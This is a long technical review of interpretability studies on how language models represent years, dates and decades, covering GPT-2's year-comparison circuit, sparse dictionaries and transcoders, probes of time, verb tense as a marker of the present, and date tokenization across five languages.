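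If the linear method targeted only the value of YY, it could have left digit circles like those in Llama 3 intact. The MLPs could also work as a lookup table that stores a memorized set of larger endings for each of the 97 start endings. Hanna and colleagues think the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic.

### The same digits in other sentences

The transfer tests are better evidence about whether the circuit represents years. The last column gives the share of GPT-2's performance that remained when only the original circuit received the real prompt.

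| Prompt | Suitable ending | GPT-2's preference | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | larger | larger | 98.8% |
| The price of that watch ranges from 17YY to 17 (with dollar signs) | larger | larger | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | larger | larger | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | smaller | larger | over 90% |
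| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | smaller | larger | over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | larger | YY itself | other components |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | smaller | evenly spread around YY | other components |

For the rising list, adding the MLP in layer 7 and two more heads raised the figure from 67.8% to 90.3%. GPT-2 therefore uses the whole original circuit and some extra components for this task.

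Most of the mechanism also works when the number is an amount of money, which counts against a circuit reserved for years. The misfires are stronger evidence, because the same components favor larger endings both for the start of a war that ended in 1732 and for years BC, so patching them improves the answers. If the circuit represented years as points in time, the model should choose an earlier year in the first case and count down in the second.

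The circuit isn't a general greater-than operation either. GPT-2 doesn't use it for "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give the right answer. Something about the sentence seems to activate it, but the text doesn't have to be very specific. After a short list of random four-digit numbers that start with the same two digits, GPT-2 mostly predicted an ending larger than the last one, again using this circuit. This tendency faded as the list grew and was gone at about 20 numbers.

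These results fit a circuit for two-digit endings in a year-like frame better than a circuit for years. In every prompt that activates it, the model has to complete a number that begins with the same digits as an earlier one. Even the price has no comma, so it still looks like a year. The tests don't show what happens with ordinary two-digit quantities, or with four-digit numbers that have no temporal role. Another useful test would be the prompt "From the year 1785 to the year 18", where 10 is a valid ending even though it is smaller than 85. A circuit that compares only the endings would favor 86 and above.

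### The task in newer models

Automatic circuit-search methods still use this task as a benchmark, for example in *IBCircuit* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026). However, the heads that Hanna and colleagues found may be specific to GPT-2. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) gave similar prompts to three models with about a billion active parameters each, and all three chose a valid ending 99.6% of the time. Xu then disabled the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the final position to the start year's two-digit ending.

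| Model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −68.6 |
| OLMo 1B | −0.6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −4.6 |

Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. In OLMoE, disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered performance slightly more (6.0 points) than disabling the heads that attend to the start year. Attention to the start year therefore doesn't show that a model depends on those particular heads.

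The accuracy figures may understate the effect in OLMo. Xu used no start ending above 88, so an answer of 99 counted as correct on every prompt. The same problem led Hanna and colleagues to measure cutoff sharpness. OLMo's average score advantage for valid endings over invalid ones did fall, from 5.0 to about 3.0.

### A dictionary for the attention heads

Since the heads carry YY to the final position, their outputs are a natural place to look for units that respond to years or decades. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained small SAEs on the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2, mainly to find circuits quickly. They used ten prompts, half with impossible spans such as "from 2024 to 19", and recorded the most active latent for each head on each prompt. They counted a head as part of the circuit if many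 of its recorded latents appeared only on the possible spans.

This method selected 29 heads. When O'Neill and Bui replaced the outputs of all other heads with those from the 01 version of the prompt, the probability difference was 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for the full model and 71.3% for the heads in Hanna's circuit. Replacing every head's output gave −40.3%. The samples differ, but Hanna and colleagues found a similar value, −36.6%, after removing their circuit, so the model had lost nearly all of the ability.

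In a more exploratory analysis, O'Neill and Bui trained an SAE with 100 latents on year spans from several centuries to see whether particular latents would correspond to particular endings. In a two-dimensional map of the latents' activations across all heads, the centuries separated almost perfectly. The endings were much less orderly. They went from low to high in one cluster but had no visible order in another.

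That is surprising because only the ending matters in this task, and O'Neill and Bui don't explain it. One possible reason is that their method averages each head's output over the whole prompt, where the century appears twice and the ending once.

The latents' activations were also reduced to two dimensions for individual heads. In some heads, low and high endings separated, and many examples from about the same decade fell on almost the same point. Other heads showed a noisier gradient from low to high.

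O'Neill and Bui's plots of four heads are weak evidence that GPT-2 groups years by decade. Endings from the same decade nearly overlap, as they would in a decade block, and a shared token can't explain this because each ending is a single token in GPT-2. But a smooth curve would look similar, and O'Neill and Bui didn't measure whether 39 lies closer to 30 than to 40. The dictionary could also produce the overlap. If only a few latents distinguish the years in a head, all the years for which they are inactive will fall on the same point. O'Neill and Bui also chose these heads to show a variety of behaviours, and they didn't intervene on the heads' latents.

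### Replication with cross-layer transcoders

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied single-layer transcoders to this task. Each transcoder is a dictionary that reproduces one MLP block. The important latents in layer 10 received their input through head 1 in layer 9, which is also in Hanna's circuit.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder that the interpretability company trained for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text. Anthropic used this kind of dictionary to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the MLP input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, so one latent can represent a step that the model spreads over several layers. The GPT-2 transcoder has 589,824 latents and a token accuracy of 59%, so it reproduces the model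 only in part.

The team built a graph of the latents' influence on one another and on the answer for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest-scoring answers, it selected the 16 latents with the most influence. It then varied the start year and calculated how much each latent favored an ending ZZ:

effect on ZZ = a · (Σ dᵢ) · u(ZZ),

where a is the latent's activation, dᵢ is the vector it adds at layer i, and u(ZZ) is the output vector for the token ZZ. The table describes some of the latents.

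| Latent | Active for start endings | Endings it favors | Active in other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all | above 12, most strongly above 60 | before later years in chronologies |
| 407684 | nearly all | above about 15 | before large numbers, including prices and measurements |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 | before larger numbers in that range |
| 349410 | only 11 | around 11 | before numbers under 30 |
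| 402486 | below 27 | low numbers | before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | odd numbers | even numbers | inside contrasts such as "pros and cons" |
| 456115 | not specified | multiples of 5 | near the token 5 |

The replication reproduced the mechanism in outline. The graph linked the start ending to the final position through many latents, mostly in later layers, and the most influential ones favored larger endings. Latent 425104 is the best candidate for a unit specific to dates, and one of the examples that activated it most strongly was a date in Roman numerals. But latent 407684 has a similar effect on the answer and is also active before prices and percentages. As with the price prompt, the model seems to complete year spans partly with general number features.

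Goodfire did not recover the moving cutoff. The team found it puzzling that latent 425104 could favor 62 even when the start ending was 90. This follows from the formula, in which the start year affects only a. As with a neuron, the start year can change how strongly a latent favors a fixed set of endings, but not where the boundary falls. To find a cutoff that moves with YY, Goodfire would have had to add up the effects of many latents, as Hanna and colleagues did with neurons.

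The choice of prompt also shaped the results. Goodfire selected latents using a prompt with the year 1711, and several boundaries lie just above 11. Latent 349410 looks like one entry in a lookup table, but this search would favor latents that are active for 11. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal similar narrow latents for other ranges. Goodfire analyzed only the final position in detail, so it did not trace how the heads carry YY there.

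The latents for even numbers and multiples of 5 have no clear counterpart in Hanna's analysis. They resemble the periodic features and last-digit units found in other models, but they could also come from this particular dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, latents that closely matched a single neuron made up roughly half or more of all activations. The remaining latents varied much more between training runs. Matching Goodfire's latent for even numbers to a neuron in GPT-2, or finding it again in a second dictionary, would make it much more likely that the feature belongs to the model.

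## Written years: distance between years, the current year and tokenization

GPT-2 can complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" without representing 1732 as a whole, because only the last two digits matter. A model needs the whole year to determine whether 1999 is close to 2001, or whether 2031 is in the future.

### Rating pairs of years

The researchers behind *The Other Mind* compared their models' ratings of year pairs with edit distance, log distance and a third distance. This one assumes that a model judges years from a reference year R near the present:

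d(i, j) = |log |R − i| − log |R − j|| for years on the same side of R,

d(i, j) = log |R − i| + log |R − j| for years on opposite sides.

They set R to 2025 for every model. On this measure, years are closer together the further they are from 2025. The distance from 1725 to 1825 is 0.41, while that from 1925 to 2015 is 2.30.

For each distance, they fitted a straight line to the ratings and calculated R squared. The last column of the table comes from a control in which the prompt presented the same digits as numbers instead of years.

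| Model | Log distance | Edit distance | Reference distance | Reference distance, digits called numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
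| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

In the four smaller models, no distance had an R squared above 0.24. The researchers conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference point in time and compress the years on either side of it, much as people do. The reference distance fit best in six of the twelve models, though sometimes by very little.

The control weakens this conclusion, because calling the digits years instead of numbers improved the fit of the reference distance in only three of the twelve models. The fit of log distance changed more consistently. Log distance fitted plain numbers best in nine models, and it fitted years worse than plain numbers in all the models in the table.

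A distance centred on 2025 can fit plain numbers because it places numbers on opposite sides of 2025 far apart. The distance from 1775 to 2275 is 11.0, but the distance from 1525 to 1775 is only 0.7. Most of the variation therefore comes from the division at 2025, which is close to where the first digit changes from 1 to 2. A model that rates numbers starting with 1 as unlike numbers starting with 2 would get much of the same score without representing the current year. One odd result of the formula is that 2015 is farther from 2035 (4.6) than from 1525 (3.9).

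The researchers also estimated the reference year without this formula. They moved a five-year window along the diagonal of the similarity grid to find where neighbouring years were rated least similar. The estimate was fairly clear for five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini-2.0-flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These models seem to distinguish recent years more sharply, possibly because their training data contains more about those years. The researchers acknowledge that other factors affect the estimates.

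### Inside the rating models

The researchers got a rough picture of how the ratings arise by training linear probes to predict each of the three distances from the hidden state at the last token of the rating prompt, using about 500,000 pairs of years. In the two smallest Llama models, log distance was the easiest to read. In the two larger ones, the reference distance became easier to read in later layers and reached about the same level as log distance. In the Qwen models, log distance became easier to read before the reference distance did, then became much harder to read in the final layers. Edit distance also became important in the later layers of several large models.

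The researchers describe this as a progression from a number to an abstract sense of time. But the model prepares its rating at the last token, so late hidden states there should resemble whichever distance fits the ratings. The result is better evidence of when the model forms its judgment than of how it stores a year.

Another analysis comes closer to testing for a year family, because it compares MLP neuron activations on the same thousand values after "Year:" and after "Number:". The researchers selected neurons that were much more active after "Year:" for over 95% of the values. These typically made up between 0.67% and 1.71% of all neurons. In the larger models, the average activation of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards the distant past and future. For past years, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained up to 76% of the variation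 in this average, with the highest figure in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B.

This selection could pick up neurons that respond to the word "Year" earlier in the prompt. Such neurons wouldn't explain the dip near the present, but the dip is evidence for a year family only if it disappears after "Number:". The researchers also did not intervene on these neurons, so we don't know whether the ratings depend on them.

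To find out whether the pattern already exists in the training text, they measured the similarity of years in three independent embedding models.

| Embedding model | Log distance | Edit distance | Reference distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Years in the distant past and future formed dense clusters, and future years were especially similar to one another. The researchers suggest that this is because text contains few events that distinguish future years from one another. That is plausible, but an embedding model is also a neural network that processes tokens, and edit distance fits nearly as well as the reference distance. The vectors therefore reflect both what people write about years and how the years are spelled.

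### Year curves from word counts

Directly counting words avoids this problem. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shape of year vectors from how often years appear near each other in text.

The argument starts with a score for each pair of words. P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting more, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. The score is

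M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

The score is zero if two words appear together as often as chance would predict and positive if they appear together more often. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate these scores, so the scores determine which vectors lie close together.

The main assumption is that the score for two years depends only on the gap between them:

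M(i, j) = C(|i − j|).

If so, 1850 and 1860 have the same score as 1950 and 1960. To see why this leads to waves, take a wave cos(kx) that runs along the years and add its values at distance d on either side of x:

cos(k(x + d)) + cos(k(x − d)) = 2 cos(kd) · cos(kx).

The sum is the same wave multiplied by a constant. Adding up the wave's values at all other years, weighted by C, therefore also gives the same wave at a different size. This makes the wave an eigenvector of the score table, and eigenvectors determine the main directions along which the word vectors vary.

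This is exact for a cycle, such as the months. Years have a first and a last member, which complicates the calculation. Karkada and colleagues solved it for scores that decline exponentially, C(d) = exp(−d/σ). Apart from centring and normalization, the vector for a year at position x is

w(x) = [a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …], with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)),

where x runs from −1 at the start of the range to 1 at the end. The size aₙ shrinks as the frequency kₙ grows, so slow waves dominate and neighbouring years get similar vectors. The slowest wave puts the years roughly in order, the next one bends them into an open arch, and the faster ones add ripples.

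Unlike the periodic features found in numbers below 1,000, these waves have periods that depend on the length of the range, not on base 10. For the years 1700 to 2020, the formula gives the slowest wave a period between 320 and 640 years.

The derivation also explains why a linear probe can read years from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, even though no single coordinate equals the year. The theory predicts that the probe's squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of waves the probe can use. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the trend by training probes on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020. A probe can therefore reach a high R squared whether the years lie on a line or on a curve made of waves.

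### The check on text and the removal test

The team tested the assumption on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of the 25,000 most common words. Each year counted as one word, so tokenization could not affect the result. After the team allowed for a constant shift, the scores for pairs of years fell exponentially as the gap between them grew. The word vectors for 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with small kinks at the two world wars, which unusually many articles discuss.

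In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the hidden states for prompts such as "In the year 1776" also formed an open curve. But years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had unusually similar hidden states. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to Gemma splitting numbers into single-digit tokens. Gemma thus seems to combine the curve expected from word counts with information about digits, as it might for any other number.

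The removal test used months instead of years. Karkada and colleagues set the score for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared near each other only by chance. The resulting word vectors, with 1,000 coordinates each, still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The researchers left May out when computing the circle because the word has another meaning.

The order survives because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i is most common at time tᵢ, so that its probability at time t is

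P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero. Averaged over the year, the probability that two words appear together then depends only on the gap between their times. Each of the many seasonal words strengthens the seasonal waves, while removing the month pairs changes only 144 scores. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

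Names, inventions and events could connect years in the same way. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment wasn't repeated with years, and years have no repeating season to connect them.

### Whether the curve can contain decade blocks

Under the exact rule, it can't. If dot products between year vectors reproduce the scores, the squared distance between two years is

‖w(i) − w(j)‖² = 2C(0) − 2C(|i − j|).

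The distance between the representations of two years depends only on how many years apart they are, so 1989 is as close to 1990 as to 1988. A sparse dictionary could still divide the curve into stretches of about ten years, but if the boundaries between latents consistently fell at the turn of a decade, something other than this distance would have to explain it.

The text itself could be that source. The vectors do depart from the rule locally, as the kinks at the world wars show. Words such as "1980s" and "eighties" could have a larger effect because they refer to ten years at once. They would connect those years much as "ski" connects the winter months, but with a sharp boundary.

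The good fit on Wikipedia doesn't rule this out. Only one in ten pairs of consecutive years crosses into a new decade, so a weaker link between those years would hardly change the average for one-year gaps. A direct test would compare pairs like 1989 and 1990 with pairs like 1988 and 1989 across many decades.

Tokenization is the other possible source. In Gemma, years that share final digits produce stripes parallel to the grid's diagonal, while in Llama 3, years that share a first token would tend to produce squares on the diagonal.

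### The current year in verb tense

Some words depend on a year's absolute position, which breaks the rule that only the gaps between years matter. People write "was" about years before the present and "will" about later ones. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* to measure where a model places the present. They gave models the prompt "In [year] there" and looked for the first year at which "is", "are" and "will" together became more likely than "was" and "were".

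Across 13 models without instruction training, the switch year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. It also shifted when the training text changed. OLMo2-7B trains in two stages. In samples of its training data, counts of the same phrase switch at 2020 in the first stage and at 2024 in the second. The model's own switch moved from 2022 to 2024.

The team used distributed alignment search, as Feucht and colleagues had for calendar sums, to find how OLMo2-7B represents the distinction. They looked for a single direction along which replacing one year's value with another's would make the model use the other year's tense. They trained on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000 and tested on 1,024 other pairs, using only prompts where the model already chose the right tense.

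They found such a direction at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22. OLMo2 splits years as Llama 3 does, so the last token of 2002 is the final 2. A random direction gave the intended tense only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where the tense didn't need to change. The search failed completely in an untrained copy of the network.

They then took the replacement value from other kinds of prompts. Some were sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", where 1789 is a quantity. Others had a word in place of the year, as in "In Amsterdam there". As a further check, they swapped years between prompts in capital letters. The table shows how often the model produced the intended tense at selected layers.

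| Layer | Number from a sum | Year, prompt in capitals | Word instead of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| 8 | 91% | 67% | 1% |
| 14 | 86% | 62% | 9% |
| 18 | 62% | 41% | 45% |
| 22 | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| 26 | 10% | 26% | 0% |

In early layers, a number from a sum controls the tense almost perfectly. This is evidence against a family of features used only for years, at least in those layers. The simplest explanation is that the model computes some property of any four-digit number, perhaps its approximate value, and later layers use that property to choose a tense when the number is a year.

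Van Adrichem and colleagues interpret the decline in later layers as a sign that the direction becomes specific to temporal contexts. The capital-letter prompts make this doubtful. They contain real years, yet swaps between them also became less reliable, and at layer 22 they worked about as well as the numbers from sums. The late directions may depend on the exact prompt as much as on whether the number is a year. Below layer 20, the numbers from sums did better than the years in capitals, although the capitals also changed the words the model had to produce.

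The choice of numbers also limits the result. The nine sums used numbers between 1066 and 2001, including 1492, 1789 and 1945, which are familiar as years. Since all of them are in the past, the swaps could only show a change towards the past tense. If the direction represents value, a number such as 3417 from a sum should push the model towards the future tense, but it might not if the direction represents recognizable historical years.

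### More than one present

The year at which a model's verb tense changes can differ from the year it gives when asked for the date. In OLMo2, the stated year became consistent only with the first round of instruction training, and disabling parts of the network revealed no stable mechanism shared with verb tense. In a version of OLMo2-1B trained to use a date it is given, an instruction naming the current year changed the model's answer to exactly that year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the tense switched at the right year for only 1.7%.

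The separation is less complete in some larger models. Given a similar instruction, Qwen3.5-27B always stated the target year, and its tense matched that year exactly in 53.3% of cases.

This complicates the idea of a single reference year in *The Other Mind*. A model can treat one year as the present when it chooses a verb tense and another when it answers questions, and the similarity ratings could depend on either year or on neither. The evidence for verb tense as a reference point is stronger, because tense changes at a measurable year and responds to interventions. But tense only separates past from future, so it is little help in working out how far apart two past years are.

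### Split dates in five languages

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compares how much word statistics and tokenization affect a model's reasoning about dates in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. The researchers translated 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into the other four languages, then wrote each question in four date formats per language, for a total of 15,000. Some formats used the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar.

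Their measure of how badly a tokenizer splits a date is

F = 0.2 · S + 0.2 · D + 0.1 · ΔN + 0.5 · θ.

S is 1 if the tokenizer splits a meaningful unit such as 2024, and D is 1 if it loses a separator. ΔN measures the extra tokens, and θ is the difference between the model's tokens and an ideal division into year, month and day. The weights come from people's ratings of how severe the splits were.

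The paper used linear probes to study how dates are represented internally. It computed average hidden states for the years 1990 to 2024 from dates in three formats: year first with hyphens, numbers with slashes, and written out. It measured linearity by the R squared of a probe for the year, and used similar probes for the month and day.

| Language | Correlation of linearity with accuracy |
|---|---|
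| English | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.75 |
| German | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.10 |

The correlations were generally strongest for the year component. Fragmentation had the opposite pattern. Its correlation with date arithmetic accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English.

Bhatia and colleagues then fitted a regression to 285,000 answers from 19 models, accounting for question difficulty and model ability. In Arabic and Hausa, which they class as low-resource languages, fragmentation was the stronger predictor (−0.126). In English, German and Chinese, linearity was stronger (0.087), and fragmentation had almost no effect (0.009). They conclude that tokenization limits models in languages with little training text, while the geometry of the models' representation of time limits them in other languages.

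The figures for individual models don't fit neatly with fragmentation as an explanation. For ordinary Hausa dates, Gemma 3's tokenizer has one of the two highest fragmentation scores (0.33), yet Gemma 3 4B has the second-highest overall accuracy in Hausa, at 46.3%. GPT-OSS 20B has a fragmentation score of only 0.13 and an accuracy of 2.0%. Every tokenizer in the comparison also splits ordinary English dates more severely than Hausa ones, so although fragmentation may make a particular Hausa format harder, it can't explain why models generally do worse in Hausa than in English.

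Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that two languages are a small basis for claims about low-resource languages. Their measure of linearity also covers only 35 years. A probe could fit so few years perfectly unless some were held out for testing, and even then, recovering only the decade would give an R squared of 0.93. Llama 3's first token for a year supplies the decade, so a high linearity score could come partly from tokenization. Training two otherwise identical models on the same text, one with single-digit tokens and one with three-digit tokens, would separate the two explanations more clearly.

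## Dates of people and works, read from their names

The title "Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no digits, so tokenization of the year can't supply its decade or explain decade blocks here. For 1987, by contrast, Llama 3's first token identifies the eighties. If a probe can read 1975 from the hidden state at the end of the title, the date must come from what the model learned about the song or about the words in its name. Word associations are harder to rule out than tokenization, because names and titles go in and out of fashion.

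### Time probes

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted probes to three sets of dated items: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. A typical input was just "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". They took the hidden state h at the last token and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which minimizes

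Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the date and the second term discourages large weights. They kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the split between training and test data. The probe therefore couldn't learn from one Queen song that the band belongs to the seventies and apply this to another. The table gives R squared on the test items, at 60% of the model's depth.

| Model | Death years | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
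|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

In the 7b model, the scores for death years and works are nearly equal, but the errors are much larger for death years. If the works are spread evenly over their 70 years, their score of 0.788 corresponds to a typical error of about 9 years. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) refitted the death-year probe on the same model and found a median error of 95 years.

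The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking Llama for the date made almost no difference, so it seems to retrieve some information about the date whenever it reads the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Their probes with an intermediate layer of 256 units did little better than the linear ones, and sometimes did worse. They took this as strong evidence for a linear code, although the results from sinusoidal probes weaken the same inference for integers.

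### Leaving out a whole decade

A linear probe can produce a timeline even if the model doesn't represent one. Suppose the model had one direction for works from the 1970s, an unrelated direction for the 1980s, and so on. The probe could give the first a weight of 1975 and the second a weight of 1985, and its predictions would be in date order even though the model represented the decades only as unordered labels.

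To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out all the deaths from one century, works from one decade or headlines from one year, trained the probe on the rest, and applied it to the missing items. A probe that had only learned separate weights for each century, decade or year would have none for the missing one. In a second test, they left out one type of item, such as books. For each item, they measured the share of other items whose predictions were closer to its true date than its own prediction was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Llama-2-70b.

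| Group left out | Death years | Works | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period, when included in training | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| Period, when left out | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.200 |
| Type of item, when included in training | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
| Type of item, when left out | 0.149 | 0.271 | 0.219 |

Leaving out a period did little harm, so neighbouring periods must share directions and the decades of works can't be unrelated labels. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that the model could still have a hierarchy of features with boundaries elsewhere. They conjecture that it uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each item as a mixture of the nearest ones, which would be much like tiling.

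The results for types of item are more mixed. The probe for death years transferred well, but the error for works rose from 0.159 to 0.271. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the probe mostly shifts the whole group in time, since the order within it stayed largely right. They treat works as the main exception, although the error for headlines also rose by half. Their description of the code as "unified" therefore suits the historical figures better than the other two sets.

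### Time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values. Llama 2 tokenizes each digit separately, so the next token is the digit for the decade. Changing the activation changed the predicted digit for a famous song, a film and a book.

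The three examples are limited evidence that the neuron affects the answer. A second experiment makes it less clear that the neuron is specific to dates. Gurnee and Tegmark set each of two time neurons to zero and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's prediction of the next token worsened most. The next token was a digit in a year in only two of these 20 passages. In nearly all the others, it was part of a title, such as the name of an album after "the third single from the album". The passages came from articles about places and popular culture, which made titles more likely to appear. Even so, the neurons may help the model recall pop music from a certain period, with the date as one part of what it recalls.

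### Learning which functions of the date are readable

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe has a fixed target, the year itself. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a probe that learns its targets. The Manifold Probe assumes that a hidden state is the sum of a part that depends only on the date z and a part for everything else:

x = φ(z) + η, with φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

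Each f is a function of the date, and each u is a direction in the hidden-state space. One function would be enough if the model placed dates on a straight line, but a curve that bends through several dimensions needs more.

In the first stage, the probe looks for a function f and weights w and b that together minimize

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz.

The last term penalizes wiggly functions. f must have a mean of zero and a mean square of one, to prevent the trivial solution f = 0. The probe then searches for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The functions come out in order of how well a linear readout can predict them.

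The second stage reverses the regression. For each function f, the probe fits x ≈ u·f(z) + c, where u is the direction in which the average hidden state moves as f changes. This direction can differ from w, because a w that reads the date well also has to cancel out other information in the hidden state. Adding up the terms u·f(z) for all the functions gives the estimated curve.

Modell applied the method to 29,503 of Gurnee and Tegmark's works in Llama 2-7b, using half for training and half for testing. At every layer, the function of the date that a linear readout could predict best was very close to the year itself, so the older probe had found the main function. But linear readouts could also predict several others, so the works lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Karkada and colleagues' co-occurrence theory predicts a curve for written years too.

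### Whether the decades are separate

The five functions can be rotated into other mixtures that describe the curve equally well. To make them easier to interpret, Modell applied Varimax, a factor analysis method that looks for mixtures close to zero at most dates and large at a few. The five rotated functions had test R squared values between 0.34 and 0.44. From their shapes, Modell concludes that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are approximately linearly separated.

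Five functions can't provide one for each of seven decades. The rotation also tends to produce bumps whether or not the model groups years by decade. Modell doesn't test this, but a small calculation with two smooth waves shows the problem. Let x run from 0 in 1950 to 1 in 2020, with dates spread evenly, and start from

√2 cos πx and √2 cos 2πx.

Neither wave has anything to do with decades. Varimax turns them by 45 degrees and produces

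cos 2πx + cos πx and cos 2πx − cos πx.

The first is positive only until about 1973 and the second only from about 1997, so the rotation has divided the 70 years into thirds. If the data ended in 2010, the same calculation would put the boundaries at 1970 and 1990, which would look like decade boundaries by coincidence. More waves produce more and narrower bumps. Five bumps evenly dividing 70 years would cover 14 years each, which is close enough to ten to suggest decades.

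Linear separation is also a weak property on a bent curve. Suppose a linear readout can recover both z and z². It can then recover

(z − 1970)(z − 1980) = z² − 3950z + 3,900,600,

which is negative during the seventies and positive at all other times. But it can equally recover (z − 1975)(z − 1985), which picks out the ten years from 1975. On such a curve, every ten-year stretch is separable, and the calendar decades have no special status.

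The Manifold Probe could better test whether Llama groups works by decade. If it does, the curve should move further between 1979 and 1980 than between 1975 and 1976, and the bumps should stay in place when the data run from 1955 to 2015. Until someone checks this, the rotated functions are evidence for a smooth curve but not for decade blocks.

### Steering along the curve

The steering experiment is better evidence that the model uses the curve. Modell chose 1,400 works from the test half, 200 from each decade, and asked the model for their release dates. At the last token of the title, he added a multiple of the curve's position for a target year z:

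x ← x + α · φ(z), with α = 100.

Here he fitted a separate three-dimensional curve for each layer. He repeated the procedure for 70 target years at each of 32 layers and measured the probability that the model's answer was within two years of the target.

On average, the answers followed the target year, though Modell claims only "some success". The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out. It fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, presumably because later positions had already copied the information from the title. Success also depended heavily on the target year. Steering barely changed the probability that the model answered with a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s.

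The size of the shift may explain this weakness. The functions have a mean of zero, so φ(z) is a displacement from the average work. If most of the works are recent, the average lies late in the range, and the vectors for the 1950s are the longest. By the paper's formulas, α = 1 would give the ordinary displacement for a work from year z, so every shift was a hundred times that size. The longest shifts may have moved the hidden state too far for the model to answer normally.

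Modell compared steering against the unaltered model, but not against a shift along a straight line. The result therefore shows that the model uses date information from the title's last token, but not that the bends in the curve are necessary.

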